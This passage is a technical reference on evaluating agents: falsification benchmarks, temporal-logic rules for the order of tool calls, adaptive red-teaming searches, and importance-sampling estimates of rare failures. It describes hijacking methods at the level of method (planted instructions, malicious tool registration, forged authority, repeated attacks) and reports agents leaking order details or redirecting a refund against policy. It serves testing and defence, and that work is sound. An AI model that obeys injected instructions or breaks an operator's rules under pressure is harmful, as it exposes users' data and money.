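The competition's benchmarks are public, so participants can adapt their programs to them. ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote a separate score for each requirement. The score for AT1, for example, rewards a high throttle and a low brake. FlexiFal's developers chose its settings by trial and error to minimize the simulations the search needed, and its results exclude the simulations used for tuning. Someone testing a new agent starts without this knowledge and would probably need more simulations than the tables show.

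Hand-written guidance did not always help. ATheNA never violated AT1 in either version of the competition. For AT54, it used only the hand-written score. When participants could choose their own input format, it failed in all ten trials, while random testing succeeded in three.

Results may also fail to replicate. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeats a study in which reinforcement learning, combined with a search over many objectives, had beaten random testing, but does not confirm the advantage. A redesigned version with deep reinforcement learning did beat random testing, so the outcome depended on design details beyond the use of reinforcement learning. Similarly, Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner of the competition because the programs work so differently and some need tuning for each experiment.

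### Why random testing is not a substitute for a fixed suite

All these comparisons except GUARD's use random testing as the baseline, and random testing is especially weak when failures lie at the extremes of the test space. If a violation requires three throttle values in the top 10% of their range and one brake value in the bottom 10%, only one random test in 10,000 meets all four conditions.

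A fixed suite can deliberately include extreme inputs. For the transmission, a tester might hold each pedal in one position for the whole run, with the throttle at 0, 50 or 100 and the brake at 0 or 325. Covering every combination, a full factorial design, takes six tests. One of them, full throttle with no brake, is the counterexample to AT1 from the start of this reference and the same input that the language model proposed at its first attempt. This suite would therefore have found a violation that 15,000 random tests missed.

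Such a suite would be less useful for requirements like CC4, where a violation may depend on changing the pedals at the right moments. But the example shows that when search does much better than random testing, this is not evidence that it would also do better than a well-designed fixed suite. In the comparison by Klück and colleagues mentioned earlier, covering arrays did better than search.

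## Fixed prompts and adaptive search for language-model agents

When a falsifier raises the throttle from 99 to 100, the car usually behaves almost as before. Text has no comparable scale, and adding the word "not" to a customer's message reverses the request while changing only a few characters. The shop agent may receive any message a person could type, so its test space is discrete and has no upper limit. Search methods that take small steps from a good test, or fit a smooth surface to earlier scores, are poorly suited to this space because they rely on similar inputs producing similar results.

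Besides their users' messages, language-model agents read emails, web pages and order records through their tools, and most designs combine this material with the developer's instructions in a single input. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can plant instructions for the agent there, which security researchers call agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. Testers therefore have to treat this material as part of the test. The agent's behaviour also varies between identical runs.

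### Rules about the order of tool calls

A tester can still state requirements precisely by treating a run as a trace, which is an ordered list of the agent's tool calls with their arguments and results. In τ-bench, the shop's policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before doing anything else. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a τ-bench task in which a customer wants to return a digital camera. The agent had a safety filter based on a second language model, but the agent still opened the order and disclosed its details without checking who was asking.

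The usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators of STL without time bounds or margins. For every order $o$, the rule is

$$\neg\,\text{open}(o)\ \ \mathbf{W}\ \ \text{verified}(o).$$

Here $\text{open}(o)$ is true at a step where the agent opens order $o$, and $\text{verified}(o)$ is true at a step where a customer lookup returns the owner of that order. With the operator $\mathbf{W}$, "weak until", the agent may not open the order before verification, or at all if verification never happens. An ordinary "until" would require verification in every run, so an agent that only answered a question about opening hours would fail.

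Suppose the agent makes four calls, and order 1 belongs to customer A and order 2 to customer B:

| Step | Tool call | Result | Rule for order 1 | Rule for order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up customer by email | Not found | Not yet verified | Not yet verified |
| 2 | Look up customer by email | Customer A | Verified | Not yet verified |
| 3 | Open order 1 | Order details | Allowed | Not yet verified |
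| 4 | Open order 2 | Order details | Allowed | Violated |

The run fails at step 4, and no later action by the agent can change that. A looser formula that only required some lookup before the first order would pass this run, as well as a run in which the only lookup had failed. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an agent that must check the distance before booking a trip. A check for Toronto to Chicago must not count for Toronto to Montreal.

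An agent that does nothing satisfies the rule, so Anand and colleagues add requirements that the agent eventually complete the task. A monitor can't detect a violation of these requirements until the conversation ends.

The monitor can't check some rules from the trace alone. For example, the shop may send a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card, so the monitor has to look up how the customer paid. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, tried to send a refund to a different account because the customer insisted, even though its instructions stated the rule.

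Agents often break rules about order. *AgentLTL* sorts its rules into six groups, including the choice of tool, the arguments, the number of calls and the overall sequence. All seven models it covers did worst on the sequence rules. The formulas still need checking. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.

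### Where a search gets its direction

In the transmission example, the robustness score could distinguish a run that reached 119.6 from one that never passed 60. With tool calls, the agent either opened the order or did not, so every passing run gets the same score, as with the airbag signal. Until a search finds its first failure, the scores don't show which test came closest to failing.

A tester can get a finer signal by repeating each test. A test that fails in three of 20 runs is a better starting point than one that never fails. But repeating tests requires many more runs, and the signal is noisy. A test with a 5% chance of failing on each run has a 36% chance of passing all 20.

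With many rules, the tester can count how many the agent broke. If the rules have weights $w_i$ and $V$ is the set of broken rules, the compliance score in *AgentLTL* is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If three rules have weights 3, 1 and 1, a run that breaks one of the lighter rules scores 0.8. This partial credit makes the score work well as a training reward. The score is less useful when searching for violations of one particular rule, since an agent that miscounts its calls may be no closer to skipping authentication.

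The third source is a judge, usually a language model, that reads the whole run and scores it. A judge can distinguish an agent that refused immediately from one that started to comply and then stopped. But a search that optimizes the score will find texts that the judge misreads as well as texts that the agent mishandles, so someone has to check the failures the search reports.

### Replaying stored prompts or adapting them

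In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed suite with a search that started from the same cases. Their program at Microsoft Research, also called CART, uses one model to write a test for the agent or model being evaluated and another to judge the result. For the fixed suite, the program sent each stored prompt unchanged and used the same judge.

CART begins with one test in each of its 12 risk categories. Later, it usually chooses a category by Thompson sampling. For a category with $f$ failures in $n$ tests, it draws a random number from the distribution

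$$\text{Beta}(f+1,\ n-f+1),$$

and it tests the category with the highest draw. The average draw is 0.33 for a category with three failures in ten tests, 0.33 for one with a single pass, and 0.08 for one with ten passes. The search therefore returns both to categories that produced failures and to those it has hardly tried. In one demonstration of 99 tests, the first 12 found nothing. After the first failure, at test 13, the program concentrated on the weakest areas, and two categories received two thirds of all tests after the initial scan.

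The judge's risk score, which combines severity with three other ratings, plays a limited part in guiding the search. Every pass scores zero, so a test the agent almost failed scores the same as one it passed easily. The model that writes the tests gets finer guidance from the agent's earlier replies and the judge's reasons.

The adaptive search produced a higher failure rate than static replay for every model with a baseline, in all three collections of cases. The gap was largest for agents that used simulated tools, where the program drew on 3,254 stored cases. Static replay found almost no failures there, while the search found substantial failure rates in every model. Most of the search's tests, and most of the failures it found, involved one mechanism, the registration of a malicious tool for the agent to use.

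This concentration makes the gap hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues did not match the tests item by item; static replay followed the order of the dataset, while the search chose its own cases and returned to whatever worked. A higher failure rate could mean that adapting a prompt makes it more effective, or only that the search ran more tests in a weak category. The comparison also lacks an arm in which a model rewrites the stored prompts without seeing results, which would show how much of the gain comes from feedback and how much from having a capable model write new prompts. The published comparison gives no confidence intervals, although a difference between almost no failures and many is unlikely to be due to chance.

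The adaptive search sometimes found less risk than the stored prompts did. In instruction-following tests, Kimi K2.6's average risk score was 0.52 with the stored prompts and 0.17 with the adaptive ones.

### One model with failure rates from 8% to 77%

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the model under test and let each of seven models write the tests and each of the seven judge them, for 49 searches in all. These used a smaller collection of cases drawn mostly from security frameworks, and the model under test had no tools. The table gives the share of tests that the judge marked as failures:

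| Model writing the tests | Lowest rate (judge) | Highest rate (judge) | Average over seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% (Claude) | 77.0% (Gemini) | 57.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.3% (Grok) | 38.7% (GPT) | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.7% (DeepSeek) | 34.0% (GPT) | 23.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.0% (Grok) | 28.8% (DeepSeek) | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.7% (Gemini) | 27.0% (Kimi) | 20.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.3% (Grok and Kimi) | 21.7% (GLM) | 13.3% |
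| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% (Claude) | 22.0% (Gemini) | 12.7% |
| None (stored prompts) | 0% (DeepSeek and Grok) | 5.5% (GLM) | 2.9% |

The same model therefore failed 8% or 77% of its tests depending on which models ran the evaluation. According to Zhang and colleagues, the choice of writer explains 73.9% of the variation, the choice of judge 5.6%, and the pairing of the two the remaining 20.5%. The writer's share depends heavily on GPT-5.5, however, and with GPT-5.5 excluded as a writer, the same calculation gives about 40% for the writer, 22% for the judge and 38% for the pairing. Each pairing ran only once, so some of the apparent pairing effect may be chance.

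Judges affect these rates both by marking each test and by influencing the next one through their verdicts. To check the marking, Zhang and colleagues had six other models review 282 of Kimi's verdicts from a run in which Kimi filled all three roles. The reviewers agreed with the pass or fail in 98.9% of cases. If that holds for other runs, differences in the judges' strictness explain little of the gap between 27.7% and 77.0%, and most of it comes from how the judges' feedback directed the search. However, the audit covers only one run, and the reviewers may make the same mistakes as Kimi.

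Longer searches do not remove the problem. With GPT-5.5 writing the tests, the failure rate under each judge had nearly stabilized by 225 tests, but at a different level for each judge. A stable rate therefore depends on the whole evaluation setup, not only on the model under test.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

People can also run an adaptive search. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes an experiment it ran with AgentDojo, a public test suite in which an agent encounters planted instructions while doing office, travel, messaging or banking tasks. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since replaced, which resisted the suite's existing attacks much better than its predecessor had.

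A team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the office tasks. On office tasks the team had set aside, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Because the new attacks weren't developed on these tasks, the increase doesn't come from tailoring attacks to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A developer who reran only the old suite would have learned that the new model resisted the old attacks, but little about how it would fare against an attacker who studied it.

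CAISI separately measured the effect of repeating attacks. Across five malicious goals, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when the team tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically all the attacks would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The 80% average implies that the chance of success varied widely between attacks, and that many attacks that failed once had little chance of ever working. However, even after 25 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on an attack's chance of success is about 11% per attempt.

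The five goals also differed greatly in consequence, but an average over them gives each the same weight. One goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, which the attacks often achieved, was to run a malicious program that could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

### Replaying saved attacks on other models

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) has three models attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing a paper or drafting replies to customers. The attacking model has up to 15 rounds and sees the replies to its earlier attempts, while the defending model starts fresh each round. A program decides whether the attack succeeded, for example by checking whether a forbidden code appears in a drafted reply. The defending models write down their decisions but have no tools to carry them out, so the results concern the models' judgment more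 than the behavior of complete agents.

The defenders were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0%, 0% and 1% of the 315 battles against each model. After 15 rounds, the rates had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the battles ended.

More attempts would raise the rate even without adaptation, so Jain and colleagues ran a control for this, which CART lacks. In three scenarios, they gave an attacker the same 15 attempts but hid its earlier attempts and the replies. It won none of 36 battles, while an attacker that could see this history won 13. Feedback in words can therefore guide a search that has no numerical score, at least in these scenarios.

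Jain and colleagues then froze the attacks from 62 successful battles and replayed each three times on all three models:

| Source of the attacks | Model that received them | Successful replays |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | The same model | 125 of 186 (67%) |
| Any model | The other two models | 44 of 372 (12%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | 6 of 114 (5%) |

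Testers can turn a search into a fixed suite by saving the failures it finds, but these results show how that can mislead. If a tester saved only the attacks that had worked on Gemini, GPT-5.4 would resist 95% of the replays, but nobody would have searched for GPT-5.4's own weaknesses. In live battles the two models' rates were much closer, at 9.5% and 16.8%. A low rate on attacks saved from another model mostly reflects how specific those attacks are to that model.

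Attacks on the more resistant GPT-5.4 transferred much more often, although they come from only 12 battles. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports a similar result from a far larger experiment, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A suite of saved attacks should therefore include some collected against the most resistant models available, and ideally an equal number collected against each model being compared.

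### Comparing models fairly

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two models' failure rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing equally well. It examines a study in which a new attack method succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new method produced 392 responses to each request and counted the most promising one, while the old method produced a single response. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$, so the two success rates are weak evidence of which method is better.

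If every model gets the same prompts and the same number of attempts, the results of a fixed suite don't depend on how inventive an attacking model was in a particular run. This is the strongest argument for using fixed suites to test agents. If two agents get different results on the same task, anyone can read both transcripts.

Identical prompts do not guarantee equal measurement, however, because a judge may read one model's answers more accurately than another's. If a model's true failure rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

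$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of good runs that it wrongly marks as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the runs of each. Suppose that for the first model the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of good runs, and for the second it catches 90% and flags 30%. The measured rates are then 46% and 60%, although the models are equally safe. Where a rule concerns tool calls, a temporal-logic monitor largely avoids this difficulty, because it applies the same formula to every trace and ignores the style of the answer.

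Programmed checks can still depend on debatable choices. Jain and colleagues' main checks ignore some forbidden text, such as a secret that a model quotes while refusing to reveal it. When they counted those cases too, successful attacks rose from 25 to 48 on Opus and from 30 to 34 on GPT-5.4, which reversed the order of the two models.

A fixed suite can also be fair but fail to distinguish between models. With the stored prompts, CART's judges found failures in at most 5.5% of Kimi's answers, or about four answers in a collection of 76 cases. If another model had two failures, the difference could easily be due to chance.

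Adaptive tests can support comparisons if the tester holds everything but the agent constant: the attacker, the number of rounds, what each side remembers, and the scoring. Jain and colleagues did this to test a defensive paragraph telling the model to distrust late additions that contradict the original material. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 in 270 battles. They fell from 23 to none in two scenarios that relied on forged authority, but stayed at 18 in one about protecting a password.

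Under the same conditions, the ranking of the three models was also fairly consistent across attackers. Whichever model attacked, Opus had the lowest attack success rate and Gemini the highest, including ties. But Opus and Gemini had opposite weaknesses that the average doesn't show. With Opus attacking in 60 battles per model, the password scenario succeeded 38 times against Opus and 12 times against Gemini, while a forged review never succeeded against Opus but succeeded 47 times against Gemini. For an organization choosing between them, results from the scenarios closest to its own work are more useful than the average.

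A stronger search isn't necessarily better for comparing models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with a search that breaks 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. The search is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe agent as against an unsafe one. If it still breaks 90% of unsafe agents but also breaks 85% of safe ones, failure is only 1.5 times as likely against a safe agent. In the hijacking competition, participants broke all 13 models, so the models can't be distinguished by whether any attack succeeded, but they can be by the number of successful attacks, which varied sharply.

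A clean result on a fixed suite can be strong evidence about fairly common failures. Kaur considers 520 independent prompts without a failure. That outcome is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the prompts resemble the use in question. That is a reasonable aim when testing for an agent's ordinary mistakes with honest customers, who do not study its weaknesses. It is much harder to justify for hijacking, because attackers can read the same public suite and try something else.

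## Estimating how often an agent fails

A search looks for dangerous tests, so its share of failures (8% to 77% in CART's searches of one model) is not a failure probability. If the tests came from a known distribution, the tester can correct for this with importance sampling, which counts each failure in proportion to how common the situation really is. This method can measure failure rates that would take millions of runs to measure with random testing, but it can also produce an estimate that looks precise and is far too low.

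### Reweighting the results of dangerous tests

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ under the operating distribution, $q(x)$ its probability in testing, and $r(x)$ the chance that the agent fails in it. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ changes nothing:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,r(x).$$

The last sum is an average over tests drawn from $q$, in which each failure counts $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. The estimate from $N$ tests is therefore

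$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failed tests}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Its average over many repetitions equals the true failure probability, provided that $q(x)$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail in real use.

Suppose a driving agent faces three kinds of trip, and the tester gives most of the tests to the two dangerous ones:

| Situation | Share of real trips | Chance of failure | Share of tests | Weight of a failure |
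|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | 98.9% | 0 | 20% | 4.945 |
| Fog at night | 1% | 2% | 40% | 0.025 |
| Child behind a bus | 0.1% | 30% | 40% | 0.0025 |

In 1,000 tests, the tester should expect eight failures in fog and 120 with the child, or 12.8% of the tests. With the weights, the estimate is $(8 \times 0.025 + 120 \times 0.0025)/1{,}000 = 0.0005$, or one failure in 2,000 trips, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 15% of the estimate. Random testing would need about 91,000 runs for the same precision.

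Suppose the agent also fails half the time when an ambulance approaches from behind, which happens on 0.2% of trips. The true failure rate is then 0.0015. If the tester's distribution never includes an ambulance, the estimate still averages 0.0005, a third of the true rate. Running more tests reduces the random variation in the estimate without correcting this error.

Giving ambulances a tiny share of the tests hardly helps. If they appear in one test in 10,000, a series of 1,000 tests misses the failure 95% of the time, and the estimate is again about 0.0005 with a calculated standard error of about 15%. In the other 5%, a single failure with a weight of 20 raises the estimate to about 0.02, about 14 times the true rate. The errors cancel out on average, so the method is unbiased, but a tester who runs the evaluation once will probably get the low estimate.

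Importance sampling also requires the tester to know $q$, which rules out many falsifiers. Bayesian optimization picks one test with certainty at each step, so every other situation has zero probability. CMA-ES draws from a known distribution, but that distribution narrows around the failures it has found, so a failure elsewhere would have a very large weight.

### A predictor trained on weaker agents

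To choose a good $q$, the tester needs to know roughly where the agent fails, but a reliable agent provides almost no failures to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, presented an early solution for agents trained by machine learning. It tested a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling and a simulated racing car that had to avoid the walls. The initial condition was the humanoid's pose or the shape of the track. The median humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and its training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes, so even an evaluation as long as the training might have recorded no falls.

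Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the initial condition, using all but the earliest episodes recorded while training the agent. The network also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it could learn how the risk changed as the agent improved.

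To search for a failure, their program drew 10,000 poses from the operating distribution, ran the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. Drawing a pose and computing a prediction took far less time than running an episode. For the car, the program drew 1,000 tracks each time. The table gives the median over five separately trained agents:

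| Agent | Episodes to first failure, random | Episodes, with predictor | Time, random | Time, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for the car and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including that time, the search was still 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

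A simpler method was to rerun the poses the humanoid had fallen from during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those poses, though it still fell from others, so a fixed suite of old failures would have given it a perfect score.

Estimating the failure probability takes a distribution of tests, because always running the riskiest pose says nothing about the others. The variance of a single reweighted result is

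$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2\,r(x)}{q(x)} - P_{\text{fail}}^2,$$

and it is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{r(x)}$. In the driving example without ambulances, this rule gives 72% of the tests to fog at night, 28% to the child and none to ordinary trips. The standard error falls from 15% to 12%, but a tester who was wrong about ordinary trips would never find out.

Nobody knows $r(x)$ in advance, so Uesato and colleagues used the predictor's value $f(x)$ instead. Their program draws an initial condition from the operating distribution and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. If the agent fails, the failure is weighted in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. They measured how many episodes each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate. They had established that rate separately with millions of random episodes. For the humanoid,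 importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. For the car, they needed 750 and 11,000.

The gain for the humanoid was therefore about 34-fold in estimation, compared with more than 3,000-fold in finding a first failure. A search can succeed by finding the easiest failure, while an accurate estimate needs tests from all the regions that contribute much to the total.

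They also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid saved during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. With importance sampling, they quickly found failures in the weaker versions and selected a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so picking the last version would not have been a good substitute.

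The key assumption is that the final agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors, though not necessarily as often. If every prediction is ten times too high, the ranking of the poses stays the same, and so does the distribution of the poses the program keeps for testing. But if a late change to the agent removes the old falls and introduces new ones from different poses, the predictor assigns those poses a low risk and the program seldom tests them, as with the ambulance.

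Uesato and colleagues describe several protections against such underestimates. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk, and their humanoid predictor also gave higher values to poses unlike any in its training data. A tester can also run random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the number of episodes, and use the estimate from those tests if they find at least several failures. None of these protections is likely to reveal a failure that is both new and too rare for random testing to find.

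### Bounding the volume of the failure region

Part-X, one of the methods in the annual falsification competition, estimates the share of the test space that violates a requirement. It divides the space into boxes and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness scores in each one. Part-X classifies a box if the model predicts with enough confidence that the whole box either satisfies or violates the requirement. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and runs more simulations there, up to a total of 2,000. It then gives a 95% confidence interval for the volume of the failure region. This volume equals the failure probability only if every input in the test space is equally likely in real use.

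Khandait and colleagues publish these intervals without analysing them in depth. The competition's random baseline can be used to check them, because the share of random tests that violate a requirement estimates the same volume. The comparison is valid only if both methods drew tests from the same space. For the five cars, the common format fixes that space: the throttle and brake each hold one value in each of 20 five-second segments. For the transmission, the rules only forbid changing inputs more often than every five seconds, so Part-X and the baseline may have used different numbers of segments.

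The table therefore covers the five cars. The random estimates count the simulations in unsuccessful trials as well as successful ones.

| Requirement | Part-X interval | Random estimate, with 95% interval | Average simulations before Part-X found a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 28% to 89% | 6% (3% to 10%) | 17.6 |
| CC2 | 23% to 100% | 8% (4% to 13%) | 17.8 |
| CC3 | 12% to 100% | 5% (2% to 9%) | 13.5 |
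| CC4 | 0 to 0 | below 0.02% | none found |
| CC5 | 21% to 59% | 3% (1% to 5%) | 29.9 |
| CCx | 0 to 0 | 0.07% (0.03% to 0.16%) | 607.1 |

Only the CC4 result is consistent with random testing, because Part-X's intervals for CC1, CC2, CC3 and CC5 lie entirely above those from random testing. Part-X's searches also suggest that the violating regions are smaller than it estimates. If at least 28% of the test space violated CC1, evenly spread tests would find a violation after about four simulations on average, but Part-X needed 17.6.

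For CCx, Part-X instead underestimates how much of the test space violates the requirement. It found a violation in all ten trials, yet its interval runs from zero to zero, and a search would practically never land in a region with no volume. Part-X also gave an interval of zero for AT52, the transmission's second-gear requirement, despite finding a violation in every trial after 66.5 simulations on average. Random testing suggests that between about 0.6% and 2.3% of the test space violates AT52. That range depends on the uncertain input format, but Part-X's own counterexamples are enough to rule out zero.

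The number of dimensions may explain the errors on the five cars, because 2,000 simulations cover so little of a 40-dimensional space that the Gaussian processes must predict most of it from sparse data. On AT52, the score changes in steps, but Part-X assumes it is locally continuous. If the fitted models predict a pass almost everywhere, both the estimated failure rate and its calculated uncertainty can shrink to zero.

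Part-X is a better falsifier than these intervals suggest. It found a violation of AT1 in all ten trials, after about 30 simulations on average, while random testing never found one. A tester could use Part-X to look for counterexamples and then check any claim about volume with separate random tests.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Whether a language-model agent fails depends partly on chance, both in which request it receives and in which of many possible answers it produces. A developer may test the agent on a thousand requests before release, and the agent may then receive billions. If all thousand answers are safe, a pass/fail record cannot show whether any request came close to causing a failure.

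*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaces each pass or fail with an elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refused when tested may have an elicitation probability of one in a hundred or one in ten million. The highest probabilities in a large set of prompts usually account for most of the risk, so the paper forecasts how they grow with the number of prompts.

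Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)$$

rises in a straight line with $\ln n$ once $n$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend it. Suppose that one prompt in 100 reaches 0.000006 and one in 1,000 reaches 0.00012. The values of $-\ln Q$ are 12 and 9, so a tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by 0.75. Extending the line gives:

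| One prompt in | $-\ln Q$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.000006 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.00012 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 0.0012 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 0.0063 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no failure, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to cause a failure about once in 160 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 2024 Claude models with prompts written to extract information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because this probability can be calculated exactly with little compute. Using at most 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they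 used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were much larger, which raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Measuring how often a model produces one specific sentence misses cases where it gives the same dangerous advice in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and checked them for a keyword that indicated the advice. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. Checking for a keyword comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, but it requires far more sampling.

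The method can fail if the ten highest values happen to be unusual or if the trend stops being linear beyond the tested range. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Attackers who learn from each refusal, like those in the hijacking experiments, violate that assumption.

### Sampling from an altered model

Several methods published in 2026 fix the prompt and estimate how often the other source of chance, the model's random sampling of words, leads to a failure. The results can also provide the elicitation probabilities required to forecast failures across prompts.

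Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply importance sampling to the model itself. They train a slightly altered copy to fail more often, sample answers from the copy, and weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this weight is a product with one factor per token. If the copy is ten times as likely as the original to choose the first token of a harmful command, and equally likely to choose every other token, the failure counts as one tenth of a failure.

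The same calculation works for an agent with tools. If the tools respond to the same calls in the same way, their probabilities cancel and only the model's choices affect the weight. But small differences accumulate, so a ratio of 0.99 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 0.00004.

Let $a$ be the share of the copy's answers that fail. Yang and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

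$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-a}{a} + \frac{D}{a}\right],$$

where $D$ measures how unevenly the copy raises the probabilities of different failures. If the copy fails half the time and makes every failure more likely by the same factor, $D$ is zero and 128 samples give a standard error of about 9%. With the same failure rate and a $D$ of 100, the standard error is about 125%. Making the copy fail more often is therefore not enough.

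Training tends to concentrate on whichever failures it finds first. Suppose an agent can delete a customer's records with either of two commands, and the copy learns to use only the first. All the failures in the sample then involve that command and have similar weights, so the estimate looks stable even though it omits failures caused by the second. Yang and colleagues limit this by penalizing the copy for moving too far from the original model, and they adjust the penalty according to how even the observed weights are. They warn that such checks cannot detect failures that never appeared in the sample.

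The tests covered 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular token, because its true probability can be calculated accurately even when it is as low as one in a billion. For 60 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. For 50-token answers and probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, getting within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million from the original model. Training the copy took another 38,400 samples for each event.

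When failures are common, the training takes more computation than the method saves. The probability that "the", "was" and "and" appear in that order within ten tokens is about 0.26%. Estimating it with this method took 96 samples instead of 1,156, but about 59 times as much computation in total. Among similar sequences, the method began to save computation when the probability fell to about three in 100,000. The savings were smaller when the words could appear in any order, because the copy then had to cover more ways for the event to happen.

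The tester also has to supply a signal that training can increase, such as the probability of a delete command. When the failure is producing a particular token, the obvious signal is that token's probability. Misleading a customer has no equally direct signal, and a signal that covers only some forms of the failure makes the estimate too low. The results are good evidence about the sampling method but weaker evidence about complex agent failures.

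### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Developers often reduce a failure by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the change that fine-tuning made to bring the failure back. For each possible next token $u$ after the text $h$, they compare its probability in the model before fine-tuning, $p_M$, and after it, $p_N$. They then define a family of models by

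$$\log p_\alpha(u \mid h) = \log p_M(u \mid h) + \alpha\big[\log p_M(u \mid h) - \log p_N(u \mid h)\big] - \log Z,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the original. Higher values reverse the fine-tuning and continue in the same direction, which should make the failure more common.

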